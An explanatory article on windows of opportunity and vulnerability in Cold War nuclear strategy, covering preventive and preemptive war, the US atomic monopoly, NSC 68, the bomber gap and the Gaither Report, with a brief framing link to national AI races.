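# Windows of opportunity and vulnerability in Cold War strategy, and what they suggest about AI races

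## What a window of opportunity or vulnerability is

In the study of war and diplomacy, a "window" is a period when the balance of power between two states is shifting, or about to shift, against one of them. A state has a window of opportunity while it holds an advantage that it expects to lose. It faces a window of vulnerability while a rival holds a temporary advantage over it, or when it expects a rival to gain one. The terms date from the 1970s, during the Cold War, when American officials and analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most US land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

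The idea is much older than the terms. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera finds it in Thucydides, the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it. Van Evera also finds it in most of the other wars he examined. A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight, threaten or bargain now. It also has a reason to doubt promises it will later be too weak to enforce. In recent years, officials and researchers have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), asking whether a country that leads in AI should act before it loses its lead.

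### One window seen from two sides

Suppose that two hostile states, Arden and Borland, both have nuclear missiles. Arden has 100. Borland has 40, all on open launch pads whose positions Arden knows. Each of Arden's missiles has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the pad it is aimed at. If Arden fires two at every pad, it uses 80 missiles, and each pad has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving if misses are independent. On average, fewer than one of Borland's missiles would remain. But Borland is building submarines that Arden will not be able to find at sea. They will sail in three years, and from then on Borland could retaliate after any attack.

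For those three years, Arden has a window of opportunity and Borland has a window of vulnerability. Arden is the declining state even though it loses no missiles, because decline here means decline relative to a rival.

During the Cold War, commentators often assumed that one side's window of vulnerability was the other's window of opportunity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) complained that Western analysts had identified a window of Western vulnerability and too quickly inferred a Soviet window of opportunity, an idea no Soviet authority had endorsed. The complaint has some merit, because Arden's advantage endangers Borland only if Arden's leaders know of it, trust it and might use it. But Soviet silence is weak evidence that Soviet leaders saw no opportunity, since a government planning to exploit an advantage would be unlikely to say so.

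One state can also face both kinds of window at once. Van Evera's example is Japan in 1941. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only in 1940. This gave Japan a brief superiority in the Pacific, which American shipbuilding would end between 1942 and 1944. In July 1941 the United States also cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with stocks for two years at most, after which its navy could not move. Japan's leaders saw an opportunity that would not return, followed by a period in which they could not defend themselves.

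Windows differ in length and origin. In 1914 German leaders saw a window of about three years, because Russia planned to complete a large military build-up by 1917. The crisis that summer also gave them a much shorter window. Germany could mobilise its army a month faster than Russia, but would lose that advantage once Russia had mobilised too. Some windows come from changes inside a state, such as economic growth or rearmament, and others from diplomacy. In 1956, for example, Israel had a rare opportunity to fight Egypt with Britain and France on its side.

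### Preventive and preemptive action

A state takes preventive action to stop an unfavourable shift in power that it expects later. Such action ranges from denying a rival some technology to starting a war. A state attacks preemptively because it believes that the enemy is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, whereas a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Arden would be acting preventively if it bombed Borland's launch pads this year because of the submarines due in three years. Borland would be acting preemptively if it saw Arden preparing to fire and launched its own 40 missiles before Arden could destroy them.

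The usual textbook case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Israel expected a coordinated Arab assault. RAND considers it arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the preceding hundred years. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is a classic preventive attack, because Iraq was not about to attack but Israel feared what it might do with nuclear weapons later. Motives can be mixed, even in the 1967 case. Van Evera notes that Arab forces were still gathering on Israel's borders, and that Israeli officers estimated each day of delay would add two hundred casualties if war came, which gave Israel a reason to fight sooner regardless of who struck first.

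The two motives call for different remedies. An advantage in striking first tempts each side to attack before the other does, and better warning systems or better-protected forces can reduce that temptation. A window tempts only the declining state, because the rising state wants to delay any war until it is stronger. Van Evera points out that better warning does not reduce this temptation, because the declining state fears its rival's future strength rather than an imminent surprise attack.

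Leaders also need different information. A government considering preemption has to assess forces that already exist, and the hard part is judging whether the enemy really intends to use them. Prevention requires a forecast of what the enemy will have in several years, and such forecasts are often wrong. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

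Official definitions of preemption are strict. The US Department of Defense's 2004 dictionary required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent" for an attack to count as preemptive. RAND thinks this is too narrow for analysis, since a state may strike to forestall an attack that it considers merely likely. Politicians, by contrast, have used the term too broadly. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US government applied "preemption" to both preemptive and preventive action, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray also objects to this broad use, and adds that the real controversy is about prevention.

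Some cases are hard to classify because the threat is years away but can be stopped only this week, such as when a reactor is about to start up or a rival is about to finish installing its missiles. American leaders faced this kind of problem in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

### What a state can do when a window is closing

War is the most drastic answer, and Japan chose it in December 1941. A limited attack aims at a particular capability, as at Osirak. Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* (2011) that its success depends on whether the strike would damage the capability, how the victim would respond, and how long the victim would need to rebuild. If the victim could rebuild within a few years, the attacker may have gained too little time to justify the risk. The victim's retaliation can also escalate the limited attack into the war that the attacker hoped to avoid.

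Coercion means threatening war to extract concessions while the state is still strong enough for the threat to work. A declining state that prefers peace may still accept a higher risk of war, because war now looks less bad than war later. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, supported an Austrian attack on Serbia even though it might draw in Russia and its allies. In Van Evera's reading, he thought Germany's window was large enough to justify risking a great war, but not choosing one.

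Much more often, states build up their own strength. An article in Military Strategy Magazine finds that declining states used some form of counter-balancing in most historical cases, such as by buying more weapons or conscripting more soldiers. Levy adds that they can look for allies or try to revive their economies. These measures take time, which is one reason he expects a rapid shift in power to be more dangerous than a slow one.

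A state can also deny its rival the technology or materials its rise depends on, through export bans, embargoes or sabotage. Denial stops short of war but can provoke it. The American oil embargo of 1941 was meant to restrain Japan, but it left Japan's leaders with limited time to act before their oil ran out.

An agreement that freezes the relative power of the two sides closes the window directly. Van Evera doubts that states can often reach one, because windows usually come from forces that diplomats do not control. Weapons are a partial exception, since governments decide how many to build. An agreement that lets the shift continue faces a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and the declining state knows this. (James Fearon and Robert Powell later formalized this argument.) In 1941, Japan's leaders doubted the value of any settlement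 with the United States because they expected the Americans to break it once Japan had weakened.

Finally, a state can wait. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. Waiting makes sense when the two states have little to quarrel about, when the declining state expects to recover, or when fighting would be worse than decline. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck held this last view and likened preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Van Evera's long list of preventive motives comes from wars that took place, so it cannot show how often governments let a window close without acting.

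### The nuclear vocabulary

Cold War arguments about windows focused on a few kinds of weapon and on what would survive an attack. The first nuclear forces were bombers, which take hours to reach a distant enemy and are easy to destroy on the ground. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile that can reach the other superpower in about half an hour. Soviet ICBMs could have hit American bomber bases in that time, but Van Evera notes that the bombers would have had enough warning to take off and escape. An ICBM in a silo, a hardened underground launch tube, cannot move. Unless its owner fires it on warning, its survival depends on the strength of the silo and the accuracy of the attacker.

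Analysts measure that accuracy by circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land. With a CEP of 500 metres, half the warheads land within 500 metres of the target. An error of that size hardly matters against a city, but it can determine whether a missile in a silo survives.

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. This can let an attacker destroy more missiles than it fires. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 100 of its missiles to destroy 50 silos. With ten warheads per missile, it could attack all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

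An attack of this kind, meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, is called a counterforce first strike. A state has a second-strike capability if it has nuclear forces that could survive such an attack and retaliate. The number of missiles is therefore a poor measure of how safe a state is. A state with far fewer weapons than its rival may be quite safe if enough of them are at sea, in the air or well hidden.

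Neither superpower could see all of the other's forces, and forecasting what the other would build over the next five years was even harder. In Washington the most authoritative forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, such as how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by a given date. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent. A mistaken forecast in an NIE could lead US officials to believe in a window that did not exist.

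### Real and imagined windows

Van Evera writes in his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". A government can imagine a window because the gap doesn't exist, or because the gap exists but can't be used. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes a case of the first kind in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). He concludes that the United States seriously overestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s and that the famous window of vulnerability never existed. Arden and Borland are an example of the second kind. Arden's advantage is real, since it can expect to destroy nearly all of Borland's 40 missiles. But each missile has a 1% chance of surviving, so there is about one chance in three that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy a city. Arden's generals might call that a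 window of opportunity, but its head of government might well disagree.

Four questions separate these possibilities.

1. Was the expected shift real? German leaders in 1914 feared a Russia that would soon be too strong to defeat, and RAND notes that they overestimated how fast its economy was growing.
2. How large was it? Levy's answer takes in speed and permanence as well as size. In the mid-1930s, he argues, Britain appeased Germany largely because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Even a small shift can alarm a rival if it crosses a threshold, such as a first nuclear weapon.
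3. Could early action have stopped it at a bearable cost? The cost includes political damage as well as casualties. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because it judged that the political price outweighed a considerable military advantage.
4. What did the state do?

Historians need different evidence to establish whether a shift was real and to explain what a government did about it. Van Evera argues that governments that wrongly believe in a window behave just as they would if it existed. The rival's archives can show what weapons it had and planned to build, but only the government's own records can show what its leaders believed at the time and whether that belief led them to act.

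## 1945–1954: The American atomic lead and the case for preventive war

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. This monopoly was the clearest real window of opportunity of the Cold War. Some American officers and officials, and a few prominent people outside government, argued for going to war before the window closed. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower decided against it.

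### The size of the lead

The American figures in the table come from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. Both sets are year-end estimates. The last column shows how many bombs American officials expected the Soviet Union to have, according to *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950.

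| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US forecast of Soviet bombs (mid-year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 | |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 | |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 | 25–40 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 | 200 |

Declassified American figures for the early years are lower, at about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and nearly 300 in mid-1950. Even these overstate what the Air Force could have done. The first bombs weighed about five tons each, and a team of some 40 men needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. By mid-1950 more than 260 could, but the American monopoly had ended at about the time the Air Force became able to exploit it.

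The bombers also needed airfields near the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, by the army historian Gian Gentile (2000), describes the first American plan for such a war, called Pincher, which relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. In 1949 a study group reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on a possible atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. The group expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but thought it might strengthen the population's will to fight. A year later the National Security Council doubted that even a completely successful attack would make the Soviet Union sue for peace or keep its army out of Western Europe.

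The American numerical lead grew from 234 bombs at the end of 1949 to more than 1,900 at the end of 1954. But the United States was losing its immunity to nuclear attack, because a few dozen Soviet bombs could destroy American or West European cities however many bombs the Americans had.

### How long the monopoly was expected to last

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate over time. Steury (2005) traces them in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946, the agency's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. British intelligence had predicted January 1951.

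The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. It was already mining usable lower-grade ore in the Urals, but prewar geological surveys suggested that it had little ore of its own, and the United States and Britain had gained control of most of the world's high-grade ore. In early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted their figures for Soviet ore, so they concluded that the programme was going badly.

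The mistaken forecasts made the window look longer than it was, so the question of war seemed urgent only after the monopoly had ended. An official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to press for a decision in 1948, when the Soviet Union could not yet have retaliated with atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

An agreement might have closed the window peacefully. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first, and by the end of the year the negotiations had stalled.

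The expected end of the monopoly probably contributed to the failure, more on the Soviet side than on the American. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945. The plan would have required him to stop while the Americans kept their arsenal until a later stage, and he would have had no way to make them give it up. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes Soviet suspicion on this point. If Stalin waited a few years, his own bomb would end the Soviet window of vulnerability without requiring him to trust an American promise. American negotiators had less reason to soften their terms if they expected several more years of monopoly.

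But the plan might have failed anyway. The National Security Council later attributed the Soviet refusal largely to inspection, because opening the whole country to foreigners was incompatible with Stalin's system. It also noted that delay made any agreement less secure, because a state with more bomb material could hide more of it.

### The argument for preventive war

Advocates of preventive war believed that the Soviet Union would eventually attack. No air defence could stop every bomber, so the side that struck first with atomic weapons would gain an enormous advantage. The United States could still strike without suffering an atomic attack in return, but it would lose that ability within a few years. They concluded that if war was coming anyway, it was better to fight it soon. Some also argued that the Soviet Union was effectively at war with the West already, or that democracies would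 mobilise fully only once a war had begun.

The case for preventive war depended on the belief that war was coming. Without that belief, the prospect of a Soviet bomb was a reason to rearm or negotiate, and starting a war would have caused the disaster Americans feared. The CIA's analysts did not share the belief. Steury cites an agency historian who found that their most consistent message in the late 1940s was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

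Outside the US government, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, expressed versions of the argument, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's archives. Within the government, the most persistent advocate was General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force. In a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, Anderson wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. By this reasoning, destroying that force first would count as defence. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll also urged the government to revise its idea of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage.

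The Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages in the Bikini report and sent the report to Truman. They noted that such a change was a political decision for the president, but they did not argue against it. The defense secretary, James Forrestal, attached a letter about legislation that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

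Gentile treats all this as evidence that the idea of preventive war was widespread. Some of it is closer to preemption, since the Bikini board worried about surprise attack and Forrestal's letter concerned stopping an attack that was being prepared. Other cases are clearer. In 1948, for example, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a former adviser to the Bikini board, strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons in a secret memorandum to the Navy's General Board.

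The argument became a public controversy in August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded the South. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post. Days later Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered to. Air Force Chief of Staff General Hoyt Vandenberg removed him from his command.

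### NSC 68 and the danger of 1954

By then Truman's advisers had rejected preventive war in writing. In January 1950, after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote the review and later helped shape the debates over Soviet missiles in 1957 and the 1970s. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the review's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*.

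Nitze's team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. They assumed that Soviet bombers would deliver 40 to 60 per cent of them on target, which meant about 100 explosions on American soil. A surprise attack on that scale, met only by the defences then planned, could destroy much of the United States' economic superiority. Soviet leaders might then be tempted to strike. The National Security Council warned that two large atomic arsenals in such a position might be "an incitement to war" instead of a deterrent.

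The United States had a window of opportunity in 1950 and faced a window of vulnerability from 1954. Nitze's team proposed using the first to prevent the second. While American atomic superiority still deterred the Soviet Union, the United States and its allies would rapidly build up their armed forces, their air and civil defences, and the atomic stockpile. The danger date would then be, in the paper's words, "pushed into the future". The Korean War, which began in June 1950, persuaded Truman and Congress to pay for much of this, and military spending roughly tripled within three years.

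The team considered war as a separate option and rejected it for two reasons. Atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The long war that would follow would devastate the allies it was supposed to protect. A surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and many people abroad would doubt that it was just, which would make it hard to build a stable peace afterwards. The National Security Council ruled out preventive war but kept the option of preemption, meaning a blow against a Soviet attack that was already on its way or about to begin.

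NSC 68 also advised against seeking a general settlement for the time being, even though a state that expects to decline should want to bargain while it is still strong. Nitze's team thought that atomic superiority gave the United States little bargaining power, since the government was not prepared to threaten atomic war to extract concessions. They also expected the build-up to improve the American position. A ban on atomic weapons alone would have weakened the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army.

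The forecast behind all this, 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, was somewhat too high. The later estimates in the table give 120 at the end of 1953 and 150 a year later. The greater weakness was in delivery, since in 1950 Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. In December 1954, at the end of the supposed year of danger, a draft policy paper by the National Security Council (1954) still predicted that the Soviet Union would need about five years to become able to strike a crippling blow.

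### Eisenhower and preventive war

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with about a thousand atomic bombs and a much larger air force than Truman had commanded in 1949. That summer, in an exercise called Project Solarium, he had three teams argue for different strategies towards the Soviet Union. The boldest strategy was to try to shrink the Soviet bloc at a greater risk of war, but no team argued for preventive war. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August. In October the National Security Council (1953) adopted a policy that relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation to deter an attack.

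Eisenhower had not dismissed preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that if the cost of staying ready to retaliate indefinitely threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that he consider deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war.

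The draft paper of December 1954 formally rejected preventive war. It acknowledged that only agreements or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, but said that starting such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its main allies, which "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". A bracketed passage added that Soviet leaders might feel forced to start a war if they believed the United States was bent on one. Eisenhower approved the final policy in January 1955. In a later paper, the National Security Council repeated the rejection and suggested reducing the threat by other means, such as an arms control agreement with safeguards.

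### Why the United States held back

An American attack on the Soviet Union never promised a quick victory with light losses during these years. Military doubts about an attack were strongest during the atomic monopoly, when the United States had few bombs and most of the Soviet army would have survived. By 1953 the American arsenal was far larger, but the Soviet Union had over fifty bombs of its own and could use them against Western Europe.

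The allies mattered for practical as well as political reasons. The early war plans relied on British airfields, and Western Europe would have suffered the first Soviet reprisals. In December 1953 Churchill, by then prime minister again, and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, objected even to using atomic weapons immediately in reply to an attack. Dulles (1953) recorded their fear that the Americans might do something morally repellent to most of the world. They would have found an unprovoked American attack much harder to support.

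*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives the most weight to Americans' moral aversion to starting wars. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," but he was defending his record after leaving office. The advocates of preventive war provide better evidence. They redefined aggression so that an American first strike would count as defence, which they would hardly have needed to do if their colleagues had accepted preventive war on its merits. Domestic politics was also a constraint. Nitze's team held that the country could go to war only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept the use of force.

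Officials usually gave several of these reasons together, so nobody can rank them with much confidence. But NSC 68 did say that the moral and political objections were enough to rule out an attack unless a Soviet strike was imminent.

Historians also disagree about how far the closing window shaped policy short of war. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that worry about the shifting nuclear balance was common at the highest levels of government. In his view, this worry explains why American leaders were cautious in Korea in 1950 and 1951, when they thought their forces too weak for a general war, and why they were more willing to threaten escalation in 1953, after the build-up. The timing fits, but there are other explanations for the change, including a new president and two years of stalemate at the front.

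Others think such ideas had much less influence. *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's letter to Dulles or the briefing he received in 1954. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, recalled that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. But Brodie was referring to people who wanted a war, whereas Trachtenberg's claim is mainly about officials who feared the coming shift in power, most of whom wanted to rearm.

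## 1955–1957: The bomber gap, Sputnik and the Gaither Report

NSC 68 named 1954 as the year of greatest danger. That year passed without a Soviet attack, but in 1955 and 1956 Americans worried that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. In November 1957 a panel of private citizens told Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might leave the American bomber force almost defenceless by 1959.

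### The bomber gap

In July 1955 Western observers at an air show near Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new four-engine Soviet jet bomber, which was far more than they had expected. The usual explanation is that about ten aircraft flew past, circled out of sight and came back with several others. American analysts took the count as a sign that the factory was already in full production, and they projected its output forward. By 1956 they expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 800 long-range bombers by 1960. Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the bomber gap, and Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested.

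Even an accurate count would not have justified the forecast, because analysts also had to assume that the factories would keep working at full capacity and that Soviet leaders wanted as many bombers as they could get.

Better evidence came from the U-2, an American spy plane. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer who advised the National Security Council, described its origins in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986). Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, had suggested pairing very sharp cameras with an aircraft that could fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet defences. U-2s began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and did not find the expected bomber fleet. Analysts cut their forecasts over the next two years, and in 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 long-range bombers. The gap actually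 favoured the United States, which had well over a thousand jet bombers.

The Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither panel, noted that Soviet factories had recently produced few long-range bombers. It concluded that Soviet leaders were taking a calculated risk by shifting much of their effort to missiles. The panel was largely right about Soviet priorities, but its interpretation meant that evidence against a bomber gap now supported fears of a missile gap.

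### What Sputnik showed

The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had successfully tested an ICBM. Eisenhower and Dulles discussed a public reply on 28 August, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A second, much heavier satellite followed a month later.

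The launches proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but not that the Soviet Union had a usable weapon. A warhead, unlike a satellite, has to survive re-entry into the atmosphere and land near its target. Americans also could not tell from two launches how many rockets Soviet factories could build or how quickly crews could fire them. The rocket in fact needed hours of preparation on an exposed launch pad.

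It was also still in flight tests, and the Soviet Union had no operational ICBMs in late 1957. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint of the Gaither Report with a critical foreword, put the number at probably fewer than a dozen.

### From fallout shelters to nuclear strategy

The National Security Council authorised the Gaither study on 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik's launch, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report. Popular accounts, such as RallyPoint's *7 nov this day in us military history*, often wrongly say that Eisenhower appointed the panel in response to Sputnik. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the boards of both the Ford Foundation and RAND, began to assemble the panel in May, and Sprague took over as director when Gaither fell ill in September. Most of the work was therefore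 under way before Sputnik, but the panel delivered its report five weeks after the launch, to a much more anxious government.

The Council asked the panel how best to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, whether with "active" defences, such as anti-aircraft missiles, or "passive" ones, such as shelters. It also asked the panel to look at the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces and the economic and political effects of any large change in defence programmes.

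Sprague attributed the wider scope of the study to Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had led a secret study of American bomber bases. Wohlstetter argued that protecting the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force, would save more lives than shelters could, because an enemy who expected retaliation would probably not attack. He briefed Gaither and RAND's other trustees, and the panel accepted his argument. It was a good argument, but in accepting it the panel moved from questions about radiation and concrete to questions about Soviet missile production and intentions, on which there was far less evidence.

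More than ninety people took part in the Gaither study. The steering committee included MIT professor Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Brookings Institution and several business executives. The senior advisers included former defense secretary Robert Lovett, Chase Manhattan Bank chairman John McCloy and physicist Ernest Lawrence. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC 68, and Andrew Marshall of RAND were project members. Other members came from Boeing, Lockheed, Raytheon and Hughes Aircraft. These companies stood to gain from higher military spending, but that alone does not show that their employees biased the findings. Snead's *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (1997) attributes the panel's conclusions as much to its members' preconceptions as to the evidence they examined.

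That evidence was mostly second-hand. The panel reviewed existing studies and intelligence estimates, questioned officials and visited military headquarters. Some members saw especially secret material. Richard Bissell of the CIA, who ran the U-2 programme, was on the roster, but most of the other members probably knew nothing of the flights. The panel complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. It conceded in a footnote to its list of Soviet weapons that no single figure was precise, but insisted that the overall picture was well established.

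The panel based much of this picture on economic trends. It estimated that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing 50 percent faster. It put combined Soviet spending on the armed forces and heavy industry at $57 billion a year, about the same as American spending. If Soviet military spending kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American military spending stayed level, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much on its military as the United States within a decade.

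### The forecast for 1959

The panel divided the future into four periods. It defined a "decisive" attack as one that would essentially remove the victim's ability to strike back, reduce its society to chaos, or both.

| Period | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| Late 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | The United States could make a decisive attack. Either side could destroy most of the other's long-range bombers by surprise. |
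| 1959 or early 1960 to 1961–62 | Soviet ICBMs could destroy SAC on the ground. The United States would probably have no comparable missile force and no warning of a missile attack. |
| 1961–62 to 1970–75 | Both sides would have many more ICBMs. An attack by either could be decisive unless the victim had fallout shelters. |
| From 1970–75 | Missiles would be far more accurate. A temporary technical advance could allow either side to come close to annihilating the other. |

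The panel was describing an American window of opportunity that would close in about two years, followed by a window of vulnerability. It did not suggest using the first window to attack. It said that once SAC was on alert, the United States might have its best chance to negotiate from strength, since its military position might never be so good again. The panel also thought its timetable showed the need for a dependable arms agreement, but it did not say what one should contain, and nearly all of its proposals concerned weapons and defences.

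The panel warned that by 1959 SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to ICBMs with megaton warheads. It wrote that "the next two years seem to us critical" and called the risk of not acting immediately unacceptable.

The forecast assumed that American programmes would not change and that Soviet programmes would go as the panel supposed. The timetable gives no number of Soviet missiles, only a "significant" capability, although the danger depended on the number. The panel expected early missiles to have a CEP of several miles. If the CEP was five miles, and a warhead would wreck any bomber parked within five miles of the explosion, each missile would have an even chance of destroying its target base. Five missiles would leave the base about a 3 per cent chance of escaping. SAC had about 30 main bases in the United States, so the attacker would need about 150 working missiles, far more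 than a few test rockets, all arriving before the bombers could take off.

The panel's most urgent proposals would cost $19 billion between 1959 and 1963, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. SAC would keep perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off within the warning time, spread its aircraft over more airfields and put many of them in blast-resistant shelters. The Air Force would plan for an initial force of 600 ICBMs instead of 80, and 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60. The Navy would have about 18 submarines with Polaris missiles by 1965, rather than six.

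Another $25 billion would pay for stronger air defences, a missile defence system for cities, and fallout shelters for the whole population. In one of the attacks the panel studied, about half of an unprotected population would be casualties, and the shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties. The full programme would add almost $12 billion to spending in 1961, its most expensive year.

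### Eisenhower's response

Gaither gave Eisenhower the main conclusions on 4 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) for that meeting, Gaither said that an attack could already destroy SAC on the ground. Eisenhower thought American forces were stronger than the panel believed, because SAC could disperse to overseas bases and the United States and its allies could threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for five years, so he thought the critical period was five years away, not two.

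Eisenhower also objected to the panel's sense of emergency. Someone had recently advised him to ask the public for a short burst of effort instead of describing a problem that could last forty years. He thought this would be inaccurate, because the country had to carry the burden until the Soviet system changed from within. He complained that democracies seemed able to act only in a crisis, and that "government by crisis" was not the right way to proceed.

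The full National Security Council heard the report on 7 November. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records an argument by Dulles that applies to windows in general. He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest territorial gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height, and no appreciable gains since acquiring large nuclear forces. The military balance was therefore a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would do. He agreed that the United States must preserve its ability to retaliate at all costs, but feared that a huge military programme would leave too little money for economic competition with the Soviet Union.

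Shelters were the hardest proposal to sell. Dulles said that the United States could write off its European allies if it sheltered its own people and left theirs exposed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that in January 1958 budget officials calculated that the government could afford the most urgent measures out of existing taxes, but that shelters would produce a deficit of $19 billion over five years. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack before the shelters were finished. Trying to close one window of vulnerability could therefore have opened another during construction. In March the Council approved only research and a few prototypes, according to a later State Department *Editorial Note*.

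Eisenhower was more receptive to the proposals on bombers. He told Gaither that he agreed with dispersing SAC and protecting its fuel and weapons, and that military spending would have to rise above $38 billion. Sprague recalled that Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, began later Council meetings on continental defence by reporting how many bombers could take off within the warning time.

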